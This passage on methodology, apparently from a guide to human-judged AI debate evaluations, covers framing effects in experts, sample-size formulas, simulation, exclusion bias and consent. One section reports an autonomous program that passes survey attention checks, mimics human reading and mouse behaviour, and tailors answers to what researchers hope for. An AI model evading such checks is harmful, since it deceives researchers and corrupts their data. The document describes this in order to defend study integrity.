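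For a rewording study of trained contractors, Khan's panel with a looser filter is the best of the four to copy. For a first test of whether a phrasing has any effect, Carro's approach is better because it is cheap to repeat. Crowdworkers can also be accurate enough. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) reports a series of large fact-checking studies in which non-experts' judgments of whether statements were true often matched those of experts, though quality varied with timing and with the workers' experience. But matching experts on average does not show whether the same worker would give the same verdict next month.

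### Does expertise protect people from wording?

Psychologists have tested experts mainly with framing problems. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read how many patients survived each treatment, and another read how many died. Among doctors, 84% chose surgery after reading survival figures and 50% after reading mortality figures. The effect was no smaller for doctors than for patients.

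Moral philosophers spend their careers examining cases whose description might mislead them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave professional philosophers and other academics problems such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The order of the cases and the use of "saved" or "die" to describe outcomes influenced philosophers about as much as the other academics. This was true even of philosophers who reported expertise on the issue being tested. Horvath and Wiegmann (2022) later tested five biases and found that expert ethicists were slightly less susceptible than laypeople to some of them.

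Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014) found larger framing effects in US intelligence agents than in college students when both groups chose between gambles framed as gains or losses. The agents were also more confident in their choices. The researchers suggest that experience teaches people to rely on the gist of a problem, such as "some people die", instead of the exact numbers. If so, the reliance on gist that makes experts fast could also make them sensitive to phrasing.

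Other studies did find that expertise or skill with numbers gave some protection against such effects. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 US federal magistrate judges on five common errors of judgment. The judges were less affected than laypeople by whether a settlement offer was framed as a gain or a loss, but about as susceptible to irrelevant numbers and hindsight. Peters and colleagues (2006) found that people who were good with numbers rated a student's work similarly whether they read that she got 74% right or 26% wrong, while people who were worse with numbers rated her higher when they read "74% right".

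These results make more sense if protection comes from a specific skill rather than from status or years of practice. Someone who automatically turns "26% wrong" into "74% right" has both versions in mind, so it matters less which one they read. An ecologist may do the same with two descriptions of an oxygen reading, but that skill doesn't help her when a debater rewords a point about contract law. This is a guess, since none of these experiments used debates. Most also used problems without a right answer, and a switch from survival to mortality is a larger change than an ordinary paraphrase.

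An experimenter can't assume that small transcript changes leave specialists' verdicts unaffected, or that an effect found among crowdworkers will also appear among specialists. A claim about specialists has to be tested on specialists. Comparing the two groups also requires retesting the judges in each on the same transcripts, to correct for differences in consistency.

### Participants who use AI

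An online judge may ask a chatbot for help, or may not be a person at all. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) asked Prolific participants whether they had used language models to answer open-ended survey questions, and about a third said yes. Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* that around 30% of workers used a model for a summarizing task. Both studies concern writing, where a model saves the most effort. Fewer people may use a chatbot to choose between two answers, since that takes one click, but a chatbot could still save them the several minutes it takes to read the debate.

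Fully automated participants are harder to catch. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes surveys on its own. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. It kept a consistent personal background, adjusted its writing to the education level it was given, and could simulate reading times and mouse movements. It could also work out what a researcher hoped to find and produce answers that confirmed it. The study did not measure how many survey participants are programs, and that share remains uncertain.

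The checks in recent debate studies would not stop a program like this. Carro and colleagues told participants not to use chatbots, asked one question about the debate and removed people who finished too fast. In the detective-story experiment, Liu and colleagues removed people who read faster than 400 words a minute. This isn't evidence that their data contain automated answers, but the checks can't rule them out. Khan's requirement of a written explanation is no longer much help either, because a filter that keeps the best-written explanations could now favor people who had a model write them.

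Participants' use of AI does more harm in a stability study than in an ordinary survey. A model may give nearly the same verdict each time it reads a text, which would lower the retest flip rate. It may also react to rewording very differently from a person. Suppose human judges flip 25% of the time on retest and 26% across versions, while a model flips 4% of the time on retest and 14% across versions. If the model answers for a fifth of the participants, the observed rates are 20.8% and 23.6%. The excess flip rate rises from 1 point to 2.8 points, and most of it comes from the model.

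The error can also make the flip rate too low. Westwood's program stored its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. If such a program recognized the case at the second reading, it could repeat its verdict on every copy and paraphrase, which would eliminate all flips. Similarly, if a participant asks a chatbot to summarize the debate, the summary may leave out the edited phrasing, and her verdict would stay the same because she never saw the edit. Recruiting more participants doesn't reduce any of these errors.

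Some precautions still help against casual AI use. Veselovsky and colleagues found that asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copying and pasting, cut use by about half. The experimenter can also ask about AI use after the last verdict and promise that the answer won't affect payment. These measures wouldn't stop someone determined to cheat or an automated program.

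Stopping those requires evidence that a person is present. The most dependable options are sessions in a laboratory or on a live video call, with the judge's screen visible. These are too expensive for several hundred people, but the experimenter can randomly assign some judges to supervised sessions and compare them with the rest. If supervised judges flip on 25% of retests and unsupervised judges on 12%, AI use is one likely explanation. Supervision may also make people more careful, but that would lower their flip rate, so a gap in this direction is stronger evidence of AI use than a gap in the other. Similar rates are reassuring but don't rule out AI use, because some kinds of it raise the flip rate and others lower it.

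If the judges in the target population will work with an AI assistant, banning AI would make the study less realistic. The experimenter should then give every judge the same assistant and record what it shows them. The results may not apply to judges who use a different assistant.

### What specialists should do

A study of ordinary judges still needs specialists to confirm which answer is correct and to help decide whether each edit preserved the meaning, but they should not give the verdicts. A crowdworker may not notice that replacing "oxygen concentration" with "oxygen saturation" changes the measurement. Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false statements about subjects such as nuclear fusion and synthetic embryos, and list the lack of review by domain experts among the study's limitations.

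Bowman's study used a similar division of labor, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of ordinary participants and that of experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only evaluate the results at the end. In Bowman's simplified version, published answer keys replaced the experts. In a rewording study, specialists do most of their work at the start and then have no contact with the judges.

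When specialists are also the target population, the experimenter needs two separate groups of them, because those who compare the versions to check the edits can no longer serve as judges. In a small field, this may use up most of the available specialists. A few can then check the edits while the rest judge, even if that leaves only enough judges for a rough estimate.

### What the same money buys

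Suppose an experimenter has $12,000 to estimate a net shift from 48 pairs of transcripts. Each judge needs ten minutes per debate and never reads the same case twice. The prices are invented, but the trained panel is modelled on Khan's.

| | Experts | Trained panel | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour, with fees | $100 | $35 | $20 |
| People recruited | 12 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Introduction or training | 2 hours | 8 hours | 10 minutes |
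| People kept | 12 | 17 | 900 |
| Verdicts per person kept | 48 | 48 | 2 |
| Total cost | $12,000 | $11,760 | $12,000 |
| Usable verdicts | 576 | 816 | 1,800 |
| 95% margin of error for the net shift | ±8.2 points | ±6.9 points | ±4.6 points |

An expert costs $1,000 for ten hours. A crowdworker costs $10 for half an hour, but the experimenter excludes the quarter who fail checks. Recruits to the trained panel spend as long training as judging, and the experimenter also pays to train the eight people she drops.

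The margins assume that each version receives half of the verdicts and that the verdicts split evenly between the two answers. With *N* independent verdicts, the standard error of the net shift is then 1/√*N*, which is 4.2 points for the experts and 2.4 for the crowdworkers. The experts' true margin is probably wider, because 48 verdicts from one person carry less information than 48 from different people.

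Crowdworkers are still better value for detecting an effect even if many of them are careless. Suppose the phrasing shifts attentive judges in both groups by 10 points. If a fifth of the remaining crowdworkers choose at random, the shift measured across all of them is 8 points, or 3.4 standard errors, compared with 2.4 for the experts. About 43% of them would have to choose at random before the experts gave the clearer result.

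That advantage depends on the two groups reacting alike to the wording, and the evidence on framing gives no reason to assume they do. If specialists will judge in practice, an estimate from specialists with a margin of 8 points is more useful than one from crowdworkers with a margin of 5. The budget also has no money for supervised sessions. Moving $2,000 of the crowdworkers' share into supervision would leave enough for about 1,500 verdicts and widen the margin from 4.6 to 5.1 points, a small loss of precision in exchange for some evidence that humans gave the answers.

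Measuring a flip rate requires every judge to come back for a second reading, which affects the choice of judges. For studies with several sessions, Soprano recommends paying workers for the parts they complete and considering bonuses. A trained panel has an advantage because its members already expect weeks of work and the training cost covers both readings. An experimenter who needs only the net shift can start with crowdworkers, then spend more on experts or a trained panel once she knows which phrasings are worth testing.

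## How many judges, transcripts and verdicts are needed

The budget in the last section would buy between 576 and 1,800 usable verdicts, depending on who judges. That can be enough to detect a moderate net shift, but it is far too few to detect a small excess flip rate. The experimenter therefore has to calculate the number of verdicts needed for each separately.

Both calculations start from the smallest effect worth detecting. An 8-point net shift is a reasonable target for a first study, since the gap in accuracy between debate and consultancy in Michael and colleagues' study was only 10 points. The experimenter also chooses the power, which is the chance of a statistically significant result if the true effect is that large. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, so a rewording that has no effect would still produce a significant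 result in one study in 20. They also assume at first that each judge handles one case and judges decide independently.

### McNemar's test for the net shift

When judges read both versions of a case, the usual test for a net shift is McNemar's test. It uses only the judges who flipped. If *g* judges moved toward the speaker whose words changed and *h* judges moved away, the test statistic is

*z* = (*g* − *h*) / √(*g* + *h*).

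If the rewording favors neither side, flips in the two directions are equally likely, and *z* falls between −1.96 and 1.96 in about 95% of studies. A value outside that range is significant at the 5% level. The test shows only whether more judges moved one way than the other, not whether the flip rate is high. Three invented results from 366 judges illustrate this.

| Moved toward the edited speaker | Moved away | Flip rate | Net shift | *z* |
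|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40 | 30% | 8.2 points | 2.86 |
| 150 | 150 | 82% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 3% | 2.5 points | 2.71 |

The result is significant in the bottom row, where hardly any judges changed their verdict, but not in the middle row, where most did.

Statisticians disagree about which version of the test to use. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* (Düvel and Kopiez, 2022), a guide to experiments in which people classify paired stimuli one at a time, favors an exact version based on the binomial distribution. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions across 9,595 scenarios and advises against the exact one. Its false positive rate averaged 2% instead of the intended 5%, so it misses more real effects. The simple formula above sometimes had a false positive rate over 5%, but never over 5.4%.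 The mid-*p* test never exceeded 5% and had almost as much power as the simple formula. Fagerland and colleagues' advice is the better guide because they measured the error rates, and either of the two versions they recommend, the simple formula or the mid-*p* test, will do for a study with hundreds of judges.

To plan the study, let *F* be the flip rate across versions and *d* the net shift, both written as proportions. Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare Paired Proportions*, an online calculator, uses a formula that Connor published in 1987. With 80% power and a 5% level, it becomes

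*n* = [1.96 √*F* + 0.84 √(*F* − *d*²)]² / *d*².

If 30% of judges flip and the net shift is 8 points, *n* is 366 judges, who give 732 verdicts between them.

An older formula by Miettinen, which Düvel and Kopiez use, gives 360 pairs. *Power and sample size evaluation for the mcnemar test* (Lachin, 1992) compared several such formulas with exact calculations and found that this version of Miettinen's tends to give too few pairs. Connor's usually gives slightly too many, so it is the safer choice.

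The number of judges needed depends far more on the assumed flip rate than on the choice of formula. Suppose the edited speaker wins 46% of verdicts on the original and 54% on the reworded version. At least 8% of judges must then flip, and about 50% will if each judge's two verdicts are independent. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* uses the same two limits for how often two medical tests disagree about a patient. Detecting the 8-point shift takes 96 judges if 8% of them flip, 243 if 20% do, 489 if 40% do and 611 if 50% do. The number rises because the extra flips cancel each other out, which adds noise without adding to the shift.

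Some software takes the flip rate in another form. Stata's *power pairedproportions* accepts the shares of verdicts on the two versions and the correlation between a judge's two verdicts. Shares of 46% and 54% with a correlation of 0.41 are equivalent to a flip rate of 30%.

### Separate groups or both versions

If different judges read the two versions, each version needs

*n* = 7.85 × [*P*(1 − *P*) + *Q*(1 − *Q*)] / *d*²

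judges, where *P* and *Q* are the shares of verdicts for the edited speaker. The constant is the square of 1.96 + 0.842. With shares of 46% and 54%, the formula gives 610 judges per version, or 1,220 judges in all. The paired design would need 30% as many people and 60% as many verdicts.

That saving depends on how often a judge's two verdicts agree. *To Match or Not to Match?* (Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson, 2018) examines the same choice for audit studies of discrimination, in which researchers send job applicants to employers and record which ones get called back. The employer corresponds to the judge, and can receive either a matched pair of applicants, one with an arrest record and one without, or only one of the two.

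Vuolo and colleagues calculated how many employers a study needs to detect a 5-point gap with 90% power. A matched study needs 603 employers if 85% of them treat both applicants alike, 1,035 if 75% do, and 2,305 if 45% do. (The chapter's text gives the last figure as 55%, but its formula produces 2,305 only at 45%.) An unmatched study never needs more than about 2,100 per group, so matching can waste effort when employers usually treat the two applicants differently.

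A paired design, in which each judge sees both versions of a transcript, should need no more verdicts than separate groups, and usually fewer, because a judge's two verdicts should agree at least as often as two unrelated verdicts would. This may not hold in hiring experiments, where an employer with one vacancy may reject the second applicant because she has already called back the first. A judge has no similar reason to reverse herself, unless she notices the edit and reacts to it.

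Using fewer judges is not always better, because all 366 would have to return for a second reading, and memory of the first could shrink the shift they show. An experimenter who follows the earlier advice to take the net shift from first readings needs 610 judges per version, and any second readings are extra data. The paired figure of 366 is mainly useful when judges are scarce and there is good evidence that the first reading does not influence the second.

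### Testing the excess flip rate

To test the excess flip rate, the experimenter compares judges who read both versions with an equally large retest group, split evenly between the two versions. If *F* is the flip rate across versions and *R* the average retest flip rate, each group needs

*n* = 7.85 × [*F*(1 − *F*) + *R*(1 − *R*)] / (*F* − *R*)²

pairs of readings. Detecting a flip rate of 30% against a retest rate of 25% takes about 1,250 pairs per group, so 2,500 people have to read a case twice. Detecting 15% against 10% takes about 680 per group. The difference is 5 points in both comparisons, but rates near zero vary less by chance.

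A 5-point excess is a large effect. The excess flip rate is the average squared shift in judges' choice probabilities, so a 5-point excess is what a 22-point shift in every judge would produce. Smaller shifts are much harder to detect this way. Suppose half the judges choose the edited speaker with probability 0.8 on the original and 0.9 on the reworded version, and the other half do so with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. Every judge has shifted by 10 points, and the speaker's share of verdicts rises from 45% to 55%. But the flip rate is 26% across versions and averages 25% on retest, an excess of only 1 point.

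Detecting that single point takes about 29,800 pairs of readings per group, or roughly 119,000 verdicts. Detecting the 10-point net shift in the same judges takes about 390 judges per version, or 780 verdicts.

| Effect to detect | Assumption | Needed | Total verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net shift of 10 points | Separate groups, 45% against 55% | 389 judges per version | 778 |
| Net shift of 8 points | Separate groups, 46% against 54% | 610 judges per version | 1,220 |
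| Net shift of 8 points | Both versions, 30% flip | 366 judges | 732 |
| Net shift of 5 points | Separate groups, 47.5% against 52.5% | 1,566 judges per version | 3,132 |
| Excess flip rate of 5 points | Retest flip rate of 10% | 683 pairs per group | 2,732 |
| Excess flip rate of 5 points | Retest flip rate of 25% | 1,248 pairs per group | 4,992 |
| Excess flip rate of 2 points | Retest flip rate of 25% | 7,547 pairs per group | 30,188 |
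| Excess flip rate of 1 point | Retest flip rate of 25% | 29,818 pairs per group | 119,272 |

The crowdworkers in the last section cost $12,000 for 1,800 usable verdicts, or about $6.70 per verdict. At that price, detecting the 8-point net shift with separate groups costs about $8,000, detecting the 5-point excess at a 25% retest rate costs about $33,000, and detecting the 1-point excess costs about $800,000. These figures don't account for people who fail to return for the second reading.

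If a judge's two readings are independent, the true excess cannot be negative, so the experimenter can reasonably use a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. Detecting 30% against 25% then takes about 980 pairs per group instead of 1,250. She has to choose this test before seeing the data, and it doesn't prevent a false excess caused by memory.

A study large enough to measure the excess flip rate also measures the net shift well. With 1,248 pairs in each group, the first readings alone provide 1,248 verdicts on each version, enough to detect a net shift of 5.6 points. A study designed to measure the net shift, however, may not include the second readings needed to measure the excess flip rate.

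An experimenter who hopes to find no effect needs an even larger study. To show that the net shift is smaller than 5 points in either direction, she needs the whole 95% interval to fall between −5 and 5. If the true shift is zero, she needs about 2,100 judges per version for an 80% chance of success, compared with 1,566 to detect a real 5-point shift. For the excess flip rate, at a retest rate of 25%, she needs about 5,800 pairs per group for an 80% chance of putting a one-sided 95% upper limit below 2 points. Even with that limit, every judge's choice probability could have shifted by up to 14 points.

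### Several cases per judge

Recruiting a new judge for every case is wasteful when training takes hours. But ten pairs of readings from one judge tell you less than ten pairs from ten judges, because the same person's responses tend to resemble each other. Statisticians call this clustering. Lahey and Beasley, in *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies*, give the standard correction for audit studies in which each employer receives several applications. If each judge contributes *k* pairs and the within-judge correlation is *ρ*, the experimenter multiplies the required number of pairs by

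1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*.

With ten pairs per judge and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45. The 366 pairs become about 530, which requires 54 judges. With forty pairs per judge, the study would need only 27 judges, but they would read twice as many debates in total. At this correlation, the study always needs at least 19 judges, because one judge's pairs never provide more information than 1/0.05, or 20, independent pairs.

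The correlation has to describe the outcome the study analyzes. For the net shift, each pair of readings scores +1 if the judge moves toward the edited speaker, −1 if she moves away and 0 if she doesn't flip. If scores from the same judge are correlated, the rewording affects some judges more than others. When 30% of pairs flip, even a correlation of 0.05 implies that judges' personal shifts have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

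Lahey and Beasley suggest assuming a correlation between 0.10 and 0.30 when there is no pilot, which would raise the multiplier for ten pairs to between 1.9 and 3.7. Those values are for separate responses, which are correlated partly because some employers are more welcoming than others. Subtracting one of a judge's verdicts from the other cancels her general leaning, so a lower correlation is plausible for net shifts. But 0.05 is an assumption, and a study with many cases per judge should check it.

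Clustering in the excess flip rate arises differently, because some judges are less consistent than others. Suppose half the judges flip on 40% of cases, whatever the wording, and the other half on 10%. If chance puts more of the inconsistent judges in the group that reads both versions, that group's flip rate will be too high. The experimenter can avoid most of this problem by assigning reading sequences to cases instead of to judges, so that each judge reads, say, five cases in both versions and five cases twice in the same version. A judge's inconsistency then raises both flip rates about equally and largely cancels in the comparison.

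The crossed design, in which each judge reads half of their cases in each wording, has the same advantage when judges read each case only once. If each judge saw only one wording, the multiplier would have to be larger.

### Transcripts are also a sample

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized language researchers for treating the words in their experiments as if no other words existed, which he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A result could be reliable across people and still depend on the particular words they read. The problem also arises in other fields. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) point out that a comparison of two therapies should generalize to other therapists as well as to other patients.

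Ignoring one source of variation can produce many false positives. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with linguistic materials and found that the error rate of the common tests was at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases. A test meant to give a false positive 5% of the time would then give one at least half the time.

Paired transcripts remove part of the problem. *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers et al., 1999) replied to common misunderstandings of Clark's argument. According to Schuurman's (2011) summary, carefully matching the items in each condition greatly reduces the bias. In a rewording study, every debate appears in both versions, so a lopsided debate is equally lopsided in both and cannot create a shift. But the rewording may help the speaker more in some debates than in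 others. If the sample happens to contain debates where it works well, recruiting more judges will only make the estimate of that unrepresentative average more precise.

Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) show in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* that adding participants usually raises power only towards a maximum, which depends on the stimuli and can be low.

Suppose a rewording gains its speaker 8 points on average, but the gain varies between debates with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the gains follow a bell curve, the rewording hurts the speaker in about one debate in five. With *T* transcripts and *n* verdicts per version, each from a different judge, the squared standard error of the net shift is

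0.10² / *T* + 0.497 / *n*.

More judges reduce only the second term. With four transcripts, the standard error can't fall below 5 points and power can't exceed about 36%, however many judges there are. For 80% power, the standard error must be at most 2.86 points. Twelve transcripts contribute 2.89 points by themselves, so at least 13 are needed.

| Transcripts | Verdicts needed per version |
|---|---|
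| 12 or fewer | No number is enough |
| 13 | 10,760 |
| 16 | 2,610 |
| 24 | 1,250 |
| 48 | 820 |
| 100 | 690 |
| Unlimited | 610 |

These figures come from a normal approximation. An experimenter with only a dozen or two transcripts should use a *t*-test across transcripts. That test has somewhat less power, so she should plan for a few more transcripts than the table gives.

Several debates about the same story provide less information than the same number about different stories, because the effects in them may be similar. The effective number of transcripts in the detective-story experiment is therefore probably closer to four than to 68, and the experiment's intervals for single devices were already wide.

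Adding transcripts also costs money, since someone has to edit and check each pair. Doubling the number of transcripts from 24 to 48 saves about 430 verdicts per version, or about $5,700 at the crowdworkers' price, so it is cheaper overall if preparing each extra pair costs less than about $240. The $12,000 crowdworker study in the last section had 48 pairs and 900 verdicts per version, which is enough to detect an 8-point shift under these assumptions. Variation between debates widens the study's margin of error from 4.6 points to 5.4.

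The reasoning above applies when the experimenter wants to generalize to debates outside the study. If she only wants to know whether wording affected the results of a particular benchmark, and she tests every debate in it, she doesn't need to treat the transcripts as a sample. The 610 verdicts per version are then enough, before any adjustment for clustering by judge. A later study that aims to confirm a general effect should use new debates. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends this for psychology and adds that a replication often needs more stimuli than the original study.

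Each transcript in a rewording study usually has its own edit. The spread between transcripts therefore combines differences between debates with differences between edits. To separate the two, an experimenter needs several edits of each debate.

### Simulating the study

The formulas handle one complication at a time, but a real study may combine clustering by judge and by transcript, unequal dropout, lopsided debates and judges who remember their first verdict. Simulation handles these together. The experimenter writes a short program that repeatedly generates data from a study with a known effect, analyzes the data as she plans to analyze the real ones, and counts how often the analysis detects the effect.

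It is convenient to work in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), because adding to the log-odds can never push a probability below 0 or above 1. The program follows these steps:

1. For each transcript, draw its lean, meaning how strongly the average judge favors the edited speaker. Also draw the effect of its rewording, which varies around an average.
2. For each judge, draw a general leaning toward edited speakers and a personal sensitivity to rewording.
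3. For each combination of judge and transcript, draw a personal reaction to the case that stays the same at both readings.
4. Add the lean, the leaning and the reaction to get the judge's log-odds on the original. For the reworded version, add the effect of the rewording and her sensitivity to it. Convert both results to choice probabilities.
5. Assign versions exactly as in the real study, and draw each verdict at random with the right probability. At second readings, let some judges repeat their first verdict, with separate rates for copies and paraphrases.
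6. Remove judges at the expected rates of dropout and exclusion.
7. Run the planned analysis and record whether the result is significant.
8. Repeat all the steps 2,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.

With 2,000 repetitions, a power estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about 1.8 points. If the power is too low, the experimenter changes the number of judges, transcripts or cases per judge and runs the program again.

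She should also run the simulation with an average effect of zero, to see how often the analysis gives a false positive. If that happens in 12% of the simulated studies instead of 5%, the analysis is probably treating related verdicts as independent. To test a claim about the net shift in debates generally, she should still let the effects of individual transcripts vary around zero. For the excess flip rate, she has to set every effect to exactly zero, because effects that cancel on average still cause extra flips. She can then give copies and paraphrases different memory rates to see how often memory alone would produce a significant excess.

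**Setting the inputs.** Suppose that in a pilot, 40 people each read six of twelve transcripts twice, seeing the same version both times. The pilot yields 240 retest pairs and 20 first verdicts on each transcript.

| Input | How to set it |
|---|---|
| Spread of leans between transcripts | Use the spread in the edited speakers' shares of first verdicts, after subtracting chance variation |
| Judges' general leanings | Match how closely one judge's verdicts on different transcripts resemble each other |
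| Personal reactions to cases | Adjust their spread until the simulated retest flip rate matches the pilot's |
| Average effect of the rewording | Choose the smallest net shift worth detecting |
| Variation in the effect between transcripts and between judges | Try several values, such as standard deviations of 0, 5, 10 and 15 points |
| Memory and dropout | Take them from a recognition pilot and from earlier studies with similar judges |

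The correction for chance is important with so few verdicts per transcript. With 20 verdicts on an evenly matched debate, the share of verdicts for one side has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points from chance alone. If the observed shares have a standard deviation of 20 points across transcripts, the standard deviation of the true shares is about √(20² − 11²), or 17 points.

Without personal reactions, the simulated judges would be too inconsistent. In a debate that splits the verdicts evenly, every judge with the same leaning would have a choice probability of about 0.5 and flip on half of all retests. With large personal reactions, half the judges can firmly favor one side and half the other. The spread of these reactions is about right when the simulated retest flip rate matches the pilot's. If that rate is 25%, a typical judge picks her preferred side about 85% of the time.

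The average effect also needs adjusting. Adding 0.32 to the log-odds raises a probability from 50% to 58%, but from 90% only to 92.5%. An experimenter who enters 0.32 for every case will therefore simulate an average shift smaller than 8 points. She should increase the 0.32 until the simulated net shift is 8 points.

She shouldn't use the net shift from a pilot as the target. If 30 judges each read both versions of one case and 30% of them flip, the net shift has a standard error of 10 points. A true shift of 8 points could easily show up as 25 points or −5, and planning for 25 would make the main study far too small. The flip rate itself would have a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 46%, so the paired test could need anywhere from 170 to 560 judges. With the 240 pairs in the larger pilot, a 25% retest rate would have an interval of about 19% to 31%, or slightly wider after allowing for clustering.

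Because pilots are this imprecise, Düvel and Kopiez recommend recalculating the required number of participants while the study is running, first after about 30 participants and again at about 80% of the number that calculation gives, without running McNemar's test in between. However, their recalculation uses how often verdicts flip in each direction, and anyone who sees those two rates has effectively seen the result. It is safer to have a colleague report only the total flip rate and the correlation within judges. The experimenter can then recalculate the sample size with the target shift fixed at 8 points, without learning which way the verdicts are moving.

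## Running the study and interpreting the counts

Once the experimenter knows how many verdicts she needs, she should try the whole procedure on a few dozen people who will not take part in the main study. This pilot shows whether people understand the instructions, how long a debate takes to read, and roughly how often judges change their verdicts on retest.

She then writes an analysis plan and registers it by depositing a dated copy that she can't alter. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting on AI evaluations, asks for such a plan before anyone uses the evaluation. For a rewording study, the plan should specify the main result, usually the net shift from first readings, and how she will calculate its margin of error. It should also give the exclusion rules and the minimum effect the positive control must have before she will interpret a null result.

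### The order of a session

1. The judge reads the consent form and the instructions.
2. She judges a practice debate, which is the same for everyone, and answers questions about it that show whether she read it.
3. If she passes, the software randomly assigns her cases and versions.
4. She reads the first transcript and gives her verdict.
5. She rates her confidence in that verdict from 0 to 100, then moves on to the next case.
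6. After her last verdict in the last session, she says what she thinks the study was testing, and only then answers questions about repeated cases and the edit.

Random assignment comes after the practice debate so that people who fail the checks never join a group. In the final step, the open question must come first because a question about reworded sentences would reveal the study's purpose.

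*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes a good attention check for the practice stage. Participants chose the more persuasive of two arguments, and in two of the pairs the researchers had degraded one argument to make the other clearly stronger. Of 310 participants, 292 chose correctly both times. The check requires the same kind of comparison as judging a debate, so it is harder to pass by luck or habit than an instruction to click a certain button.

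### Excluding judges without creating an effect

An exclusion rule is safe if the edit can't influence who fails it. Any rule based on data collected before the judge sees her first assigned transcript meets that condition, but most rules based on later measures, including reading times, do not.

Suppose the original transcript has 800 words, the reworded version has 880, and the experimenter discards anyone who spends less than two minutes reading. On the original this removes people who read faster than 400 words a minute, but on the reworded version it removes only those above 440. People who read at speeds in between stay in one group and disappear from the other. If they make up 10% of the remaining readers of the reworded version and favor the edited speaker 80% of the time, while everyone else does so 50% of the time, the shares of verdicts for that speaker will be

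50% on the original and 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80% = 53% on the reworded version.

The rule has produced a net shift of 3 points from an edit that did nothing.

A words-per-minute limit, like the one in the detective-story experiment, removes the difference due to length. But people read smooth sentences faster than awkward ones, so the wording can still affect who passes. Measuring reading speed on the practice debate is safer. The experimenter can also discourage skimming by hiding the verdict buttons for a minimum time, which should be the same for both versions of a pair.

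Excluding participants who fail a check given after the treatment can bias the comparison, even when failure rates are similar across groups. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, repeated a survey experiment about a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory. Participants read one of several articles about how well nuclear and conventional weapons would work, then answered a question about what the article had concluded. The failure rate was 6.4% for one article and 7.5% for another, a difference that chance could explain. But 25% of those who failed after the first article were women, compared with 64% after the second. Excluding everyone who failed would have left two groups that differed in more than the article they read.

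Splitting the data by an answer given after the edit causes the same problem. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, showed people a short biography of a Colorado judge. Half of them also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee, which lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. The researchers then divided participants by how close they felt to her politically, which they had measured after the biography. The endorsement now seemed to raise support by 0.26 points among people who felt close to her and lower it by 0.46 among the rest. This probably happened because the endorsement made her seem more conservative, which changed who felt close to her. Analyzing only judges with low confidence in their verdicts would be the same mistake, because the edit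 can change confidence.

Montgomery and colleagues found this practice in 35 of 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study of AI, reports excluding 52 of 493 recruits because they could not recall a model's accuracy after the task. Excluding people based on a recall question would be risky in a rewording study, because a clearer version makes facts easier to remember.

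The experimenter should therefore flag judges who fail a later check but keep them in the main analysis. *Pander Score* (2026), a study of how far language models defer to a user's apparent beliefs, flagged a rating when the human rater reported not understanding the item, but kept it in the data. Keeping careless judges will shrink the measured effect, but that error is easier to interpret than the bias of unknown size and direction that excluding them could introduce.

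Missing verdicts need a similar allowance. If 3% of judges in each group leave after assignment and the remaining judges show a net shift of 8 points, the shift among everyone assigned could be between 4.8 and 10.8 points.

Readers also need to know which judges the results describe. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, covers studies that compare models with people. It calls for these studies to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. A rewording study should report the same details, along with how many judges in each reading sequence started, how many finished, how many came back and how many failed each check.

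### Consent when some cases repeat

The consent form has to omit that cases repeat, because judges shouldn't know this beforehand. US federal rules sometimes allow this. The Department of Health and Human Services (2021) exempts brief, harmless behavioral studies of adults from most of its requirements if participants agree to take part and the data meet certain privacy conditions. If researchers mislead participants about the study's nature or purpose, the exemption applies only if participants agreed in advance to be unaware or misled. The University of Arizona (2022) requires the same agreement even when researchers give incomplete information, as they do here.

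Guidance from Brown University recommends telling participants that researchers will explain some parts of the study only after it has ended. A consent form could truthfully say, without mentioning repeats, "You will judge debates in two sessions, about four weeks apart. We will explain some features of the study when it is over."

If the exemption doesn't apply, an ethics board can still approve a consent form that omits information. The federal rules require that the study involve no more than minimal risk, that it be impracticable without the omission, and that the omission not harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers should also give participants the missing information afterwards whenever appropriate. Other countries and institutions have their own rules, so the experimenter should ask her board. She should do this before the pilot, because the pilot also conceals the repeats.

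The explanation afterwards is called a debriefing. Defiance College's *APA Ethics Guidelines* reproduces the American Psychological Association's standards, which tell psychologists to explain any deception before data collection is over, preferably when a person's participation ends. Participants may then withdraw their data. Crowdworkers can talk to one another, so an early debriefing could reach people who haven't finished, which is a reason to wait until the last judge is done. Judges who leave after the first session should be debriefed too.

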